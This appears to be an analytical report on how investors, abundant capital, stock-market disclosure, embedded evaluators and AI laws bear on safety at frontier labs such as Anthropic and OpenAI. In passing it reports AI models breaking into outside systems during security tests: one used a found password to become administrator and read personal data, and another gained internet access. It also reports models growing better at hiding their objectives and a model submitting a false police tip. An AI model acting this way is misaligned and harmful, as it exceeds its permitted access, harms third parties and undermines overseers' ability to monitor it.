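Reuters reported that investors tried to calm the dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and other major backers. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives, and one source said they were also talking to other investors about solutions. Some investors called people they knew in the Trump administration. An industry group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote a letter expressing concern about the label, without naming Anthropic.

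These efforts mainly aimed to prevent a ban that would cover every Pentagon contractor. Investors told Anthropic that they supported it but wanted it to find a solution. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person blamed "an ego and diplomacy problem". Others said he could no longer give in, because doing so would alienate employees and the customers his stance had attracted.

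Few of Anthropic's large backers publicly defended it in its dispute with the Pentagon. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up at a meeting with Hegseth, according to *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). Amazon had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, which was also the largest user of its Trainium AI chips. But one investor said speaking up might inflame the dispute, and another said Anthropic had asked them to stay quiet, so their silence is poor evidence that they wanted Anthropic to back down.

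The six investors who spoke to Mathews (2026) for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* disagreed about the dispute. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the company's two limits but said America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. He also expected little damage, since it was "really just one contract". Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital publicly praised Amodei. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the company on balance, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't help.

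Hable's remark is the clearest statement by any investor in these episodes that safety should come before returns, but it came from a small holder. Mathews notes that Anthropic had about 270 investors besides the largest ones, that some of the six had invested through intermediary vehicles, and that one had recently sold. People who agree to talk about a company's ethics may also care about them more than most. The investors with the most influence were working privately for a settlement.

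#### How the dispute ended

Amodei made one visible concession, apologising for the tone of a leaked internal memo and saying he still hoped for a resolution (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic's investors are not on the same page in Pentagon fight*). This matched the investors' complaint about diplomacy, though nothing shows that they prompted it. He did not give up either limit, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

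Reports of the outcome differ because Anthropic brought two cases in different courts under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the Pentagon's measures were "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She permanently blocked the wider campaign, including the order to federal agencies to cut ties and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon can still choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

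On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one that the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block military uses. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely, but the court had not decided by November 20.

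A senior Pentagon official said in September that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

The investors did not get the settlement they had worked for. Anthropic kept its limits and lost the customer, and a judge, not the investors' lobbying, prevented the ban they feared most. The refusal did not ruin their investment. In May, three months after the deadline, new investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than two and a half times the February figure. Its annual revenue rate had jumped from $14 billion to $19 billion in the few weeks around the dispute. Some of that growth came from people who admired the refusal, since Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store that weekend, but most of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses.

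### Amazon's warning, June 2026

Three months after Jassy declined to defend Anthropic, Amazon helped set off a government crackdown on Anthropic's models. Herrera and Nolan (2026) traced the crackdown to Amazon researchers who were stress-testing Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released as a safe version of its more powerful Mythos model. Jassy was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns with senior officials that week, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

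The administration cited the risk that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find weaknesses in software. It moved to cut off foreign access, and Anthropic shut down its most advanced models worldwide. Jassy's warning was not the only cause. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that officials were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access and about cyberattacks more generally.

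This is the only one of the six episodes in which a large investor pushed for more restriction on a lab's models. It also comes closest to safety diligence, because Amazon's researchers tested the model themselves instead of relying on Anthropic's account. Amazon could do this partly because it sells Claude to its own cloud customers. A pension fund or VC with the same stake would not have had the staff to test the model, and probably would have had no reason to.

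Amazon's motives were probably mixed. Its cloud business would suffer if hackers used Claude to attack its customers. It also builds models that compete with Anthropic's, and it had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Herrera and Nolan describe the trigger for the crackdown as almost accidental, so Jassy may have wanted Anthropic to fix a flaw, not lose its product.

Amazon's shares in Anthropic carried no vote, which may be why the government played such a large role. A shareholder with a contractual right to delay a release could have raised the problem before the launch. Amazon instead tested a model that was already on sale, and the warning reached officials who could impose a much blunter remedy.

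### Break-ins, pauses and the stock market, autumn 2026

The most serious safety incidents became public while investors were valuing the two largest labs. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August, and from September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one gained limited internet access.

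OpenAI and Anthropic were both private at the time, with no daily share price to show how investors reacted to each disclosure, so the evidence has to come from the deals that followed.

Investors were nervous that autumn, but mostly about money. In *AI safety and financing worries multiply*, Hof (2026) described growing public alarm about rogue AI agents and growing worry among investors, and he linked the investors' worry to slower revenue growth. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth had slowed to 45% in the third quarter, and Hof thought this could cut the company's value at its listing from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. He also pointed to rising interest rates and the debts of CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI. His column is a weekly news review, not a survey of investors, so it can't rule out that some of them also valued the labs lower because of the break-ins.

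The offering price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. If the incidents reduced that price, nobody can separate their effect from that of slower growth. OpenAI's case is similar. The $1.25 trillion valuation it accepted in November was about 17% below what it had sought, but 47% above its March figure. No published account describes an investor asking for OpenAI's pauses, objecting to them, or making funding conditional on what the company did next.

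The statement against Anthropic was a sharper test because it came the day before the company's shares began trading. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause.

Buyers seemed unmoved. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price of $83, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The closing price implied a value of about $1.75 trillion.

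Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion before the underwriters bought extra shares. That beat the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

A first-day rise is a crude measure of what investors thought about safety. Banks often price new shares below what the market will pay, so a jump is common even for ordinary companies. The statement also contained little new information. Anthropic had dropped its commitment nine months earlier, and its prospectus already warned of catastrophic misuse and rogue agents. Buyers may have taken these risks into account before they agreed to $83, or they may have ignored them, and the price would look the same.

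A share price also reflects only the people who want to buy. Demand was so high that the sale could succeed without any investors who stayed away because they took the statement seriously. According to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. At the initial size, that was as much as $16 billion from people who could not question the company and could rely only on what it had published.

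### Which way did investors push?

Investors pressed a lab's leaders to reverse or soften a decision at OpenAI in 2023 and in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. They succeeded only at OpenAI. In the Pentagon dispute, investors were divided, and most of those whose views are public supported at least part of Anthropic's position. Amazon pushed in the opposite direction in June 2026, and the government responded within days. In the remaining three episodes, investors kept supplying money, and there is no public evidence that they asked for more or less caution.

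Investors' success seems to have depended less on their formal rights than on who else agreed with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back, and Microsoft's job offers made their threat to leave believable. In the Pentagon dispute, the investors who wanted a settlement faced employees and customers who admired Amodei for refusing one. Amazon had the government on its side. These cases suggest that investors can defeat a lab's safety position when its staff also oppose it, but struggle when the staff support it.

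These six episodes are a small sample and not a random one. Reporters notice public fights, but if an investor quietly persuaded a lab to delay or hurry a risky release, neither side would have much reason to talk about it. The record may therefore omit investor influence both for and against caution.

Abundant capital made it hard for any single investor to punish a lab. 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., reportedly abandoned an investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of the Pentagon dispute, but by the end of May other investors had supplied $65 billion. Similarly, xAI's round exceeded its target by $5 billion, so a fund that objected to the Grok images could have withdrawn a billion-dollar commitment and xAI would still have raised more than it sought.

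## Can abundant capital make a lab safer?

Abundant capital could make an AI lab safer, because a company with spare money doesn't have to cut safety spending, and one with many willing investors can turn away those who would rush it. Studies of factories, airlines and polluters support the idea that companies are more dangerous when they are short of money. But mines become more dangerous when demand for their metal booms, and AI labs have booming demand as well as plentiful capital. All these studies concern physical safety in other industries, not AI safety.

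### Companies short of money

Safety spending is easy to postpone. Cohn and Wardlaw explain in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) that it pays off slowly, and that serious accidents are rare enough to make the benefit hard to prove to investors. They cite the 2005 explosion that killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery, which US investigators blamed partly on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

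Cohn and Wardlaw matched US government records of workplace injuries from 2002 to 2009 with the owners' financial accounts. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries were about 5.6% higher the next year. They compared each workplace with itself over time, but something else, rapid growth for example, could both increase a company's borrowing and make its work more dangerous.

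They therefore looked at three outside events that changed some companies' cash flow but not others': a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the financial crisis, and swings in the oil price. The results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow cuts injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. The three events affected largely different companies, so a hidden cause would have had to produce the same pattern three times. Companies with more injuries were also worth less, which suggests that some companies short of money cut safety spending that would have paid for itself.

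Airline accidents hurt customers as well as staff. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986. An airline with an operating margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher had 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the average accident rate of the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The main estimate was only marginally significant, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average. Differences in management between airlines therefore probably don't fully explain the link between profits and safety.

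The link was strongest among small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents among the six largest. She suggests that large airlines may raise money more easily or that regulators may watch them more closely. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the large airlines in their access to money, so more funding might not change their safety much.

According to Brigham Young University, where a later study took place, 133 US airlines were safest between 1990 and 2007 when their profits were far above or far below target. Every 10% deviation from the target went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Airlines close to their target were the riskiest, perhaps because a small saving could be enough to reach it. A lab would be in a similar position if it were about to miss a revenue target it had to meet to receive a supplier's funding.

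### Harm to outsiders

Workers can demand higher wages for dangerous jobs, and passengers can choose another airline. But people harmed by a criminal using an AI model may never have dealt with the lab, so pollution is a closer comparison than workplace or airline safety.

Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, studied toxic releases by US companies from 1990 to 2014. Releases fell by 8% to 18% when companies gained easier access to money through the 2004 tax holiday, rises in the value of property they could borrow against, or inflows to mutual funds that pushed up share prices and let them sell new shares. The mutual fund inflows are the closest of the three to an investment boom. Goetz (2018), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility*, also found lower emissions where a change in US monetary policy had made financing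 easier.

Xu and Kim estimate that companies short of money cut their spending on pollution control by 14%, or $7.14 million a year on average. Each dollar saved costs society about $60, so by a rough calculation the average cut does $428 million of harm a year.

These polluters faced fines and lawsuits, however, and tight finances had a stronger effect where enforcement was weak, since companies saved money where they were least likely to be caught. AI labs face lighter regulation than chemical plants, so abundant money could make more difference to their safety. But a lab that expects never to pay for a harm has no financial reason to prevent it, however rich it is.

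Suppose a safety measure costs a lab $60 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm to outsiders. When money is scarce, paying for the measure also means giving up profitable projects, which raises its real cost to $100 million. If the lab expects to bear 8% of the harm, or $80 million, it will pay for the measure only when money is plentiful. If it expects to bear 2%, or $20 million, it won't pay for the measure in either case.

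### Do investors make companies less safe?

Investors sometimes push companies to cut corners. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links the power lenders gain when a company breaks a loan covenant to more dangerous workplaces, and attributes the harm to lenders' pressure to cut costs. Covenant-light loans may therefore have protected some workers.

Private-equity firms seem likely to apply even more pressure, since they buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money. Yet Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% after buyouts of listed US companies between 1997 and 2007. They compared workplaces at these companies with others of similar size in the same industry, from four years before the buyout to four years after. Surprise inspections also found fewer violations,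 so the companies had not simply stopped reporting injuries.

This result suggests that investor involvement can make companies safer. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information and monitored the business more closely. But injuries fell less when the buyout involved more debt. They fell more at companies that had probably been under pressure to produce short-term profits before the buyout, perhaps because the buyout eased that pressure, although Cohn and colleagues call that explanation speculative.

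Private-equity takeovers went worse for patients than for workers. HealthExec's *When private equity moves in, safety performance falls off* describes a study of US hospitals between 2009 and 2019 in which safety worsened after private-equity firms took over. The researchers mostly blamed staff shortages. Deaths were slightly lower, possibly because the hospitals had younger patients. Injuries cost a factory owner money through lost work and fines, while a hospital's owner may bear less of the cost of a patient's infection. An AI lab's owner may bear even less of the cost of harm to someone with no connection to the lab.

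### Why demand can cancel the benefit of cash

A boom gives companies more money but also makes it more expensive to slow down. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, separated these two effects in US metal mining. In their model, a mine chooses its output q and its safety equipment E to maximise

p·q − κ·A(q, T, E) − R·E.

Here p is the price of the metal, A is the number of accidents, κ is what each accident costs the company, and R is the cost of financing a unit of equipment. T is safety training, which takes workers away from digging and so falls as output rises. When p goes up, the company digs more and trains less, which causes accidents. But its finances also improve, so R falls and it buys more equipment, which prevents accidents. The total number of accidents could therefore rise or fall.

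Charles and colleagues tested the model with about 30 years of quarterly prices for 16 metals. World markets set these prices, so a single mine's safety record could not have caused the price changes. A 1% rise in the price of a mine's own metal led to 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker and 0.13% more safety violations. A 20% rise would mean about 3% more injuries per worker.

They then looked at mines whose parent company also owned a mine producing another metal. A rise in the other metal's price brought the parent more cash without making it more expensive to stop work at the first mine, and injuries there fell. So the extra cash did make mines safer, but when the price of a mine's own metal rose, the incentive to produce more outweighed that effect.

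AI labs face both effects. Anthropic's revenue rose 1,300% to $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), which implies about $0.2 billion a month a year earlier. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. A month without sales in that quarter would therefore have cost nearly 30 times as much as in the first half of 2025. Delaying a new model costs less, since the lab can keep selling its old ones, but that cost has probably grown similarly.

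A more valuable lab has more to lose from an accident, so the κ in the model could grow too. But κ includes only the harm that the lab itself pays for.

### Anthropic's cash and its bills

Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it when it filed its S-1, Mowshowitz reports. He put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The November version of the filing listed $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of that is due years from now. The table assumes that the total due by the end of 2030 includes the first year.

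| Period | Amount due | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $5.9 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $9.8 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449.3 billion | $2.5 billion |

A lab cannot fund a delay with money it has promised to suppliers, but Anthropic had enough left over for a short one. If it had stopped all sales for three months, it would still have owed suppliers about $18 billion, or 13% of its cash, plus salaries and other costs. Holding back one new model for three months would have cost much less.

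Several years of slow growth would be harder to survive. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $286 billion and owe $452 billion. The $166 billion gap, before salaries and other costs, is more than the $131 billion it had. November's share sales could have raised its cash to about $250 billion, less anything spent since the filing and any proceeds that went to selling shareholders. That would cover the gap, so the boom gave Anthropic room to be cautious.

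Anthropic's filing shows how it could lose that room. To meet its commitments, the company writes, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Kahn notes that Anthropic owes much of the money regardless of how much computing power it uses, while many customers can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts so that it can still pay if growth is weak. Some contracts are also flexible. According to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, either side can end a $1.25 billion-a-month computing deal with SpaceX on 90 days' notice.

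Fixed commitments could even help safety in one respect. A lab that has to pay for its chips anyway can switch them from training a new model to testing the current one without increasing its bill, though it gives up whatever else the chips would have produced.

### What labs spend on caution

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). It spent $9.7 billion on research computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. If 6% was typical, about $580 million of that went to safety. Anthropic spent $433 million on all its computing in 2023 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*), so it probably spent more on computing for safety in the first half of 2026 than on all computing in 2023.

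This is the best evidence that the boom has paid for more safety work at a lab. But one week of data can't show whether safety's share has risen or fallen, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. The other 94% of its research computing also grew. If models become more dangerous as they become more capable, safety's share of computing may matter more than the amount spent on it.

OpenAI's history shows that a rich lab can still underfund safety. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received close to that share.

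OpenAI paused training twice for safety in 2026. Its new safety monitoring also adds about 20% to its computing needs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). That would add $2 billion to a $10 billion bill for monitored computing, which a company short of money would find hard to accept. For comparison, two weeks of all Anthropic's computing in the third quarter would have cost about $1.5 billion.

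The pauses show that a well-funded lab can afford to stop briefly. They don't show that money made OpenAI willing to stop, since its security incidents gave it a separate reason. They also don't show what OpenAI would do if caution required a six-month pause.

A lab also has to decide which work to cut to make room for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. Moving computing power from customers to safety research doesn't delay new capabilities. Moving it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but customers wait longer for better models. In the model, if a full-speed race had a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving customers' computing power to safety research early would cut that chance to 51%. A 25%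 chance would fall to 14%.

These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts, but the model shows where spare money could matter. A lab with a large cash reserve can afford to serve fewer customers for a while, which is hardest for a lab that needs fast-growing revenue to pay its suppliers.

### Founder control as protection

A lab with many willing investors can refuse some of them. Suppose a lab needs $10 billion, and five investors each offer $4 billion. If two of them insist on an early launch, the lab can raise $12 billion from the other three. If only those two and one other investor had made offers, the lab would have had to accept the early launch or raise only $4 billion.

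Founders can turn this advantage into lasting protection by asking for control. Ordinary shareholders can gain from a release that is far too risky for society, so founders who can ignore them may be able to act more in society's interest. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they don't have to fear that a hedge fund will elect directors who would cut the safety budget. The studies of lenders and hospitals give some reason to value such protection.

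But the same protection lets a lab refuse investors who want more caution just as easily. If the two investors in the example had insisted on a security audit, the lab could have refused them too. Amazon, whose Anthropic shares carry no vote, took its worries about Claude to the government. Musk's control of xAI, however, did not prevent the Grok images.

The effect therefore depends on what the founders want, and outsiders can't be sure of that in advance. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, which weakens their financial reason to hurry, but they may still want to win. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unilaterally, and that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves AI that can improve itself. Founders who control their shareholders can still fear losing to rivals.

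Having an owner who demands information and can act on it seems to have made buyouts safer, and founder control removes that too. A founder who wants to be cautious has little to lose by giving investors safety data but no vote. Sharing data would not stop a founder from being reckless, but investors could at least find out before the next funding round.

### Rivals with money too

A funding boom is most likely to make a lab safer when the lab has more cash than it needs to cover its expenses, its funding doesn't depend on revenue targets, and its leaders want to spend the surplus on safety. Safe Superintelligence, which has no customers, comes closest to meeting these conditions.

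The gain is smaller for labs that race each other, because the same boom also funds their rivals. If only one lab could afford a three-month delay, its competitors would probably have too little money to benefit much from it. When all of them have billions in reserve, the others can spend those three months training models and winning customers. Each lab is richer but loses more by waiting, much as a mine lost more by stopping work when prices were higher.

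Long contracts for computing power make the problem worse, because a lab that signed them expecting fast growth cannot easily choose slower growth later. If a rule delayed every leading lab at once, each could use its reserves to pay for the wait without losing customers to a rival that had kept going.

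## Which checks on AI labs do not depend on private investors?

Stock-market rules, outside evaluators, AI laws, insurers and safety ratings can all check an AI lab without help from its private investors. Most of them reveal information about a lab, and few can stop it from releasing a model. A funding boom still weakens some of these checks, but less directly than it weakens due diligence, because a lab can't escape a law by finding a friendlier investor. Most of the evidence concerns AI labs, but the research on fraud covers companies in general.

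### Selling shares to the public

Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a company's registration document, such as Anthropic's S-1, misstates or omits something that matters to investors. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and its underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can defend themselves by proving that they investigated reasonably. The banks therefore have a legal reason to investigate, which VC firms mostly lack.

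According to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), Anthropic had 22 underwriters. The offering was about 980 million shares at $83, before the banks bought extra shares. If the S-1 proved misleading and the shares were worth only $50 when buyers sued, the buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion in all. No bank would have to pay more than the value of the shares it underwrote.

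This liability concerns what a company says, not how dangerous its products are. A lab that truthfully discloses that its safeguards are incomplete has met its duty to investors, and so has a bank that checked the disclosure. Harm to outsiders counts only if it matters to investors. Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). A false tip could seriously harm an innocent person without affecting the share price. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't vouch for Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) either, as its cover makes clear.

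#### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing contained 69,800 words about risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic said people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said its most capable models could already give meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and that people had bypassed its safeguards before and might do so again.

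Some of the warnings concern Anthropic's ability to notice a problem. Its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misbehaving model could damage that work. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that the models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that Anthropic says its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result".

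The S-1 also covers the four break-ins by Claude models during security tests. In one case, Mills writes, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more passwords, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. It had already made these incidents public, so careful readers learned little new from this part of the S-1.

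Rijo reports that a week later, on November 2, Anthropic added a more informative statement to the document, saying that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Meeting that definition could trigger extra safety rules. An investor doing safety diligence would want to know this, and every buyer could read it 17 days before trading began.

Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that its positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Such warnings are unusual because they present a concern for safety as a business risk. The company listed possible investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. It also described its open disputes with Washington, including the Pentagon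 case, and said it expected to keep supporting political groups.

#### How much the disclosures are worth

Readers disagreed about how frank Anthropic had been. Mills called the warnings the wildest in the history of stock-market listings. Mowshowitz, who follows AI safety closely, thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and noted that it mentioned extinction only briefly and in the passive voice. Both can be right, since warnings that are alarming by Wall Street's standards can seem mild to AI safety researchers.

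The length of the list is weak evidence of candour, because warnings also protect the company. A shareholder who loses money on a risk described in the S-1 will find it hard to sue. Companies also have wide discretion over how much to say. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk, compared with Anthropic's 93 of 335 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

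Staff who speak in public make it harder for a lab to say too little about risk. Before Anthropic filed, The State of AI, a news and analysis site, pointed out that one of the company's alignment leads had publicly discussed human extinction. A filing that ignored the subject would have contradicted him. The site also observed that risk disclosure rules assume the worst possible outcome is a financial loss.

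Chakravorti makes the same complaint on behalf of the public, so he wants a second document about harm to everyone else. He says the prospectus mentions people relying too much on AI only once, and never mentions workers losing skills because of it. He also cites a Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people and Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text, which is less fair to Anthropic because it was not responsible for either.

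His proposal has some basis in existing law, since Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic's reports describe its efforts more than its results. A stricter rule could require companies to report how many serious incidents occurred, who was hurt and what the company did for them.

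#### Offerings and fraud in good times

Research on fraud suggests when buyers should trust a company's own reports least. In *Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (2007), Povel, Singh and Winton model investors who read a company's public reports and then decide whether to pay for a closer look. In a simplified version, a good company turns $100 into $150, a bad one turns it into $50, and a closer look costs $5 and always reveals whether a company is good or bad. Funding a bad company loses $50, so the closer look is worth paying for if the company has more than a 10% chance of being bad.

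In ordinary times, investors may think every company has more than a 10% chance of being bad, so they look closely at all of them and a bad company gains little by faking a good report. In a boom, they may look closely only at companies with poor reports, so a bad company can avoid scrutiny by faking a good one. In an extreme boom, they fund even companies with poor reports, so bad companies don't need to cheat. Fraud is therefore most common in booms that are not extreme.

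In *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions* (2010), Wang, Winton and Yu found that US companies going public were more likely to commit fraud as investors became more optimistic about their industry, but less likely when that optimism was extreme. They also found that investors and underwriters had different incentives to monitor, so investors can't assume that underwriters' legal duty makes up for their own lack of checking. Researchers only see detected frauds, so the estimates depend on how well the statistical methods account for undetected ones.

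The same reasoning could apply to claims about safety. A lab has a reason to exaggerate its safety record only if a poor record would put some investors off. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's filing is false, and its frankness may reflect the founders' values. But Anthropic sold shares above its target range while warning of human extinction, so being frank does not seem to have hurt the sale much. If investors do not react to bad news about safety, a lab can report it honestly and has no financial reason to fix the problem.

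A boom also lets a lab put off these disclosures, because it can raise large sums from private investors instead of listing. OpenAI raised $15 billion privately in the month that Anthropic listed.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators can test a lab's models and safeguards without owning a stake in the lab. Labs have used outside evaluators for years, but have usually given them limited access to a model shortly before its release. In late 2026, the two largest labs let some evaluators work inside their companies.

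On October 15 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to an employee's. It compared these evaluators to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic said it could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it said they would work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI could redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

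METR has already criticised a lab that cooperates with it. On October 20, six days before Anthropic published its S-1, METR reviewed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

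Few investors could have produced METR's review. A typical VC firm can't test whether a model hides its objectives, but it can learn a lot in an afternoon by reading what METR publishes. However, the review includes only what METR was free to disclose, so readers can't judge the withheld examples.

Bank examiners have more power than METR because they can order changes and a bank cannot send them away. METR can publish, which bank examiners usually can't, but it works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require evaluators inside leading labs, along with other measures to slow development. Mowshowitz understands the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will host evaluators on its own, but will adopt the other measures only if the whole industry does.

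A boom could weaken evaluators because labs with billions to spend can hire away evaluators' best staff, and a lab with many willing investors doesn't need a good report to raise money. A boom can also help evaluators, since a lab about to sell shares to the public has more reason to look trustworthy. Anthropic announced METR's access 11 days before it published its S-1, but the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic gave access because of the listing.

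### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

Laws apply to labs without their consent, unlike outside evaluations that require a lab to grant access. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and report on the risks of each new model when they release it. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

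SB 53 partly turns a lab's safety promises into legal duties, but it lets the lab change the promises. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, a law of this kind could make it publish the new policy and its reasons within 30 days, but could not make it keep the old policy. The state also cannot block a release in advance. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so it would not have covered the Grok images.

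New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It was due to take effect in January 2027. It sets up an office to oversee developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. The legislature had voted for fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the negotiated version lowered the maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

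The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general models to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026 the European Commission can enforce these duties, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines for these developers can reach 3% of worldwide revenue. The 7% maximum that the World Economic Forum cites applies to banned uses of AI.

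A fixed fine shrinks relative to a company's revenue during a boom. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17.0 billion a year later, according to Rijo, so the time it took to earn $1 million fell from about an hour and a half to about eight minutes. A fine of 3% of revenue grows with the company, and on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 it would be about $1 billion.

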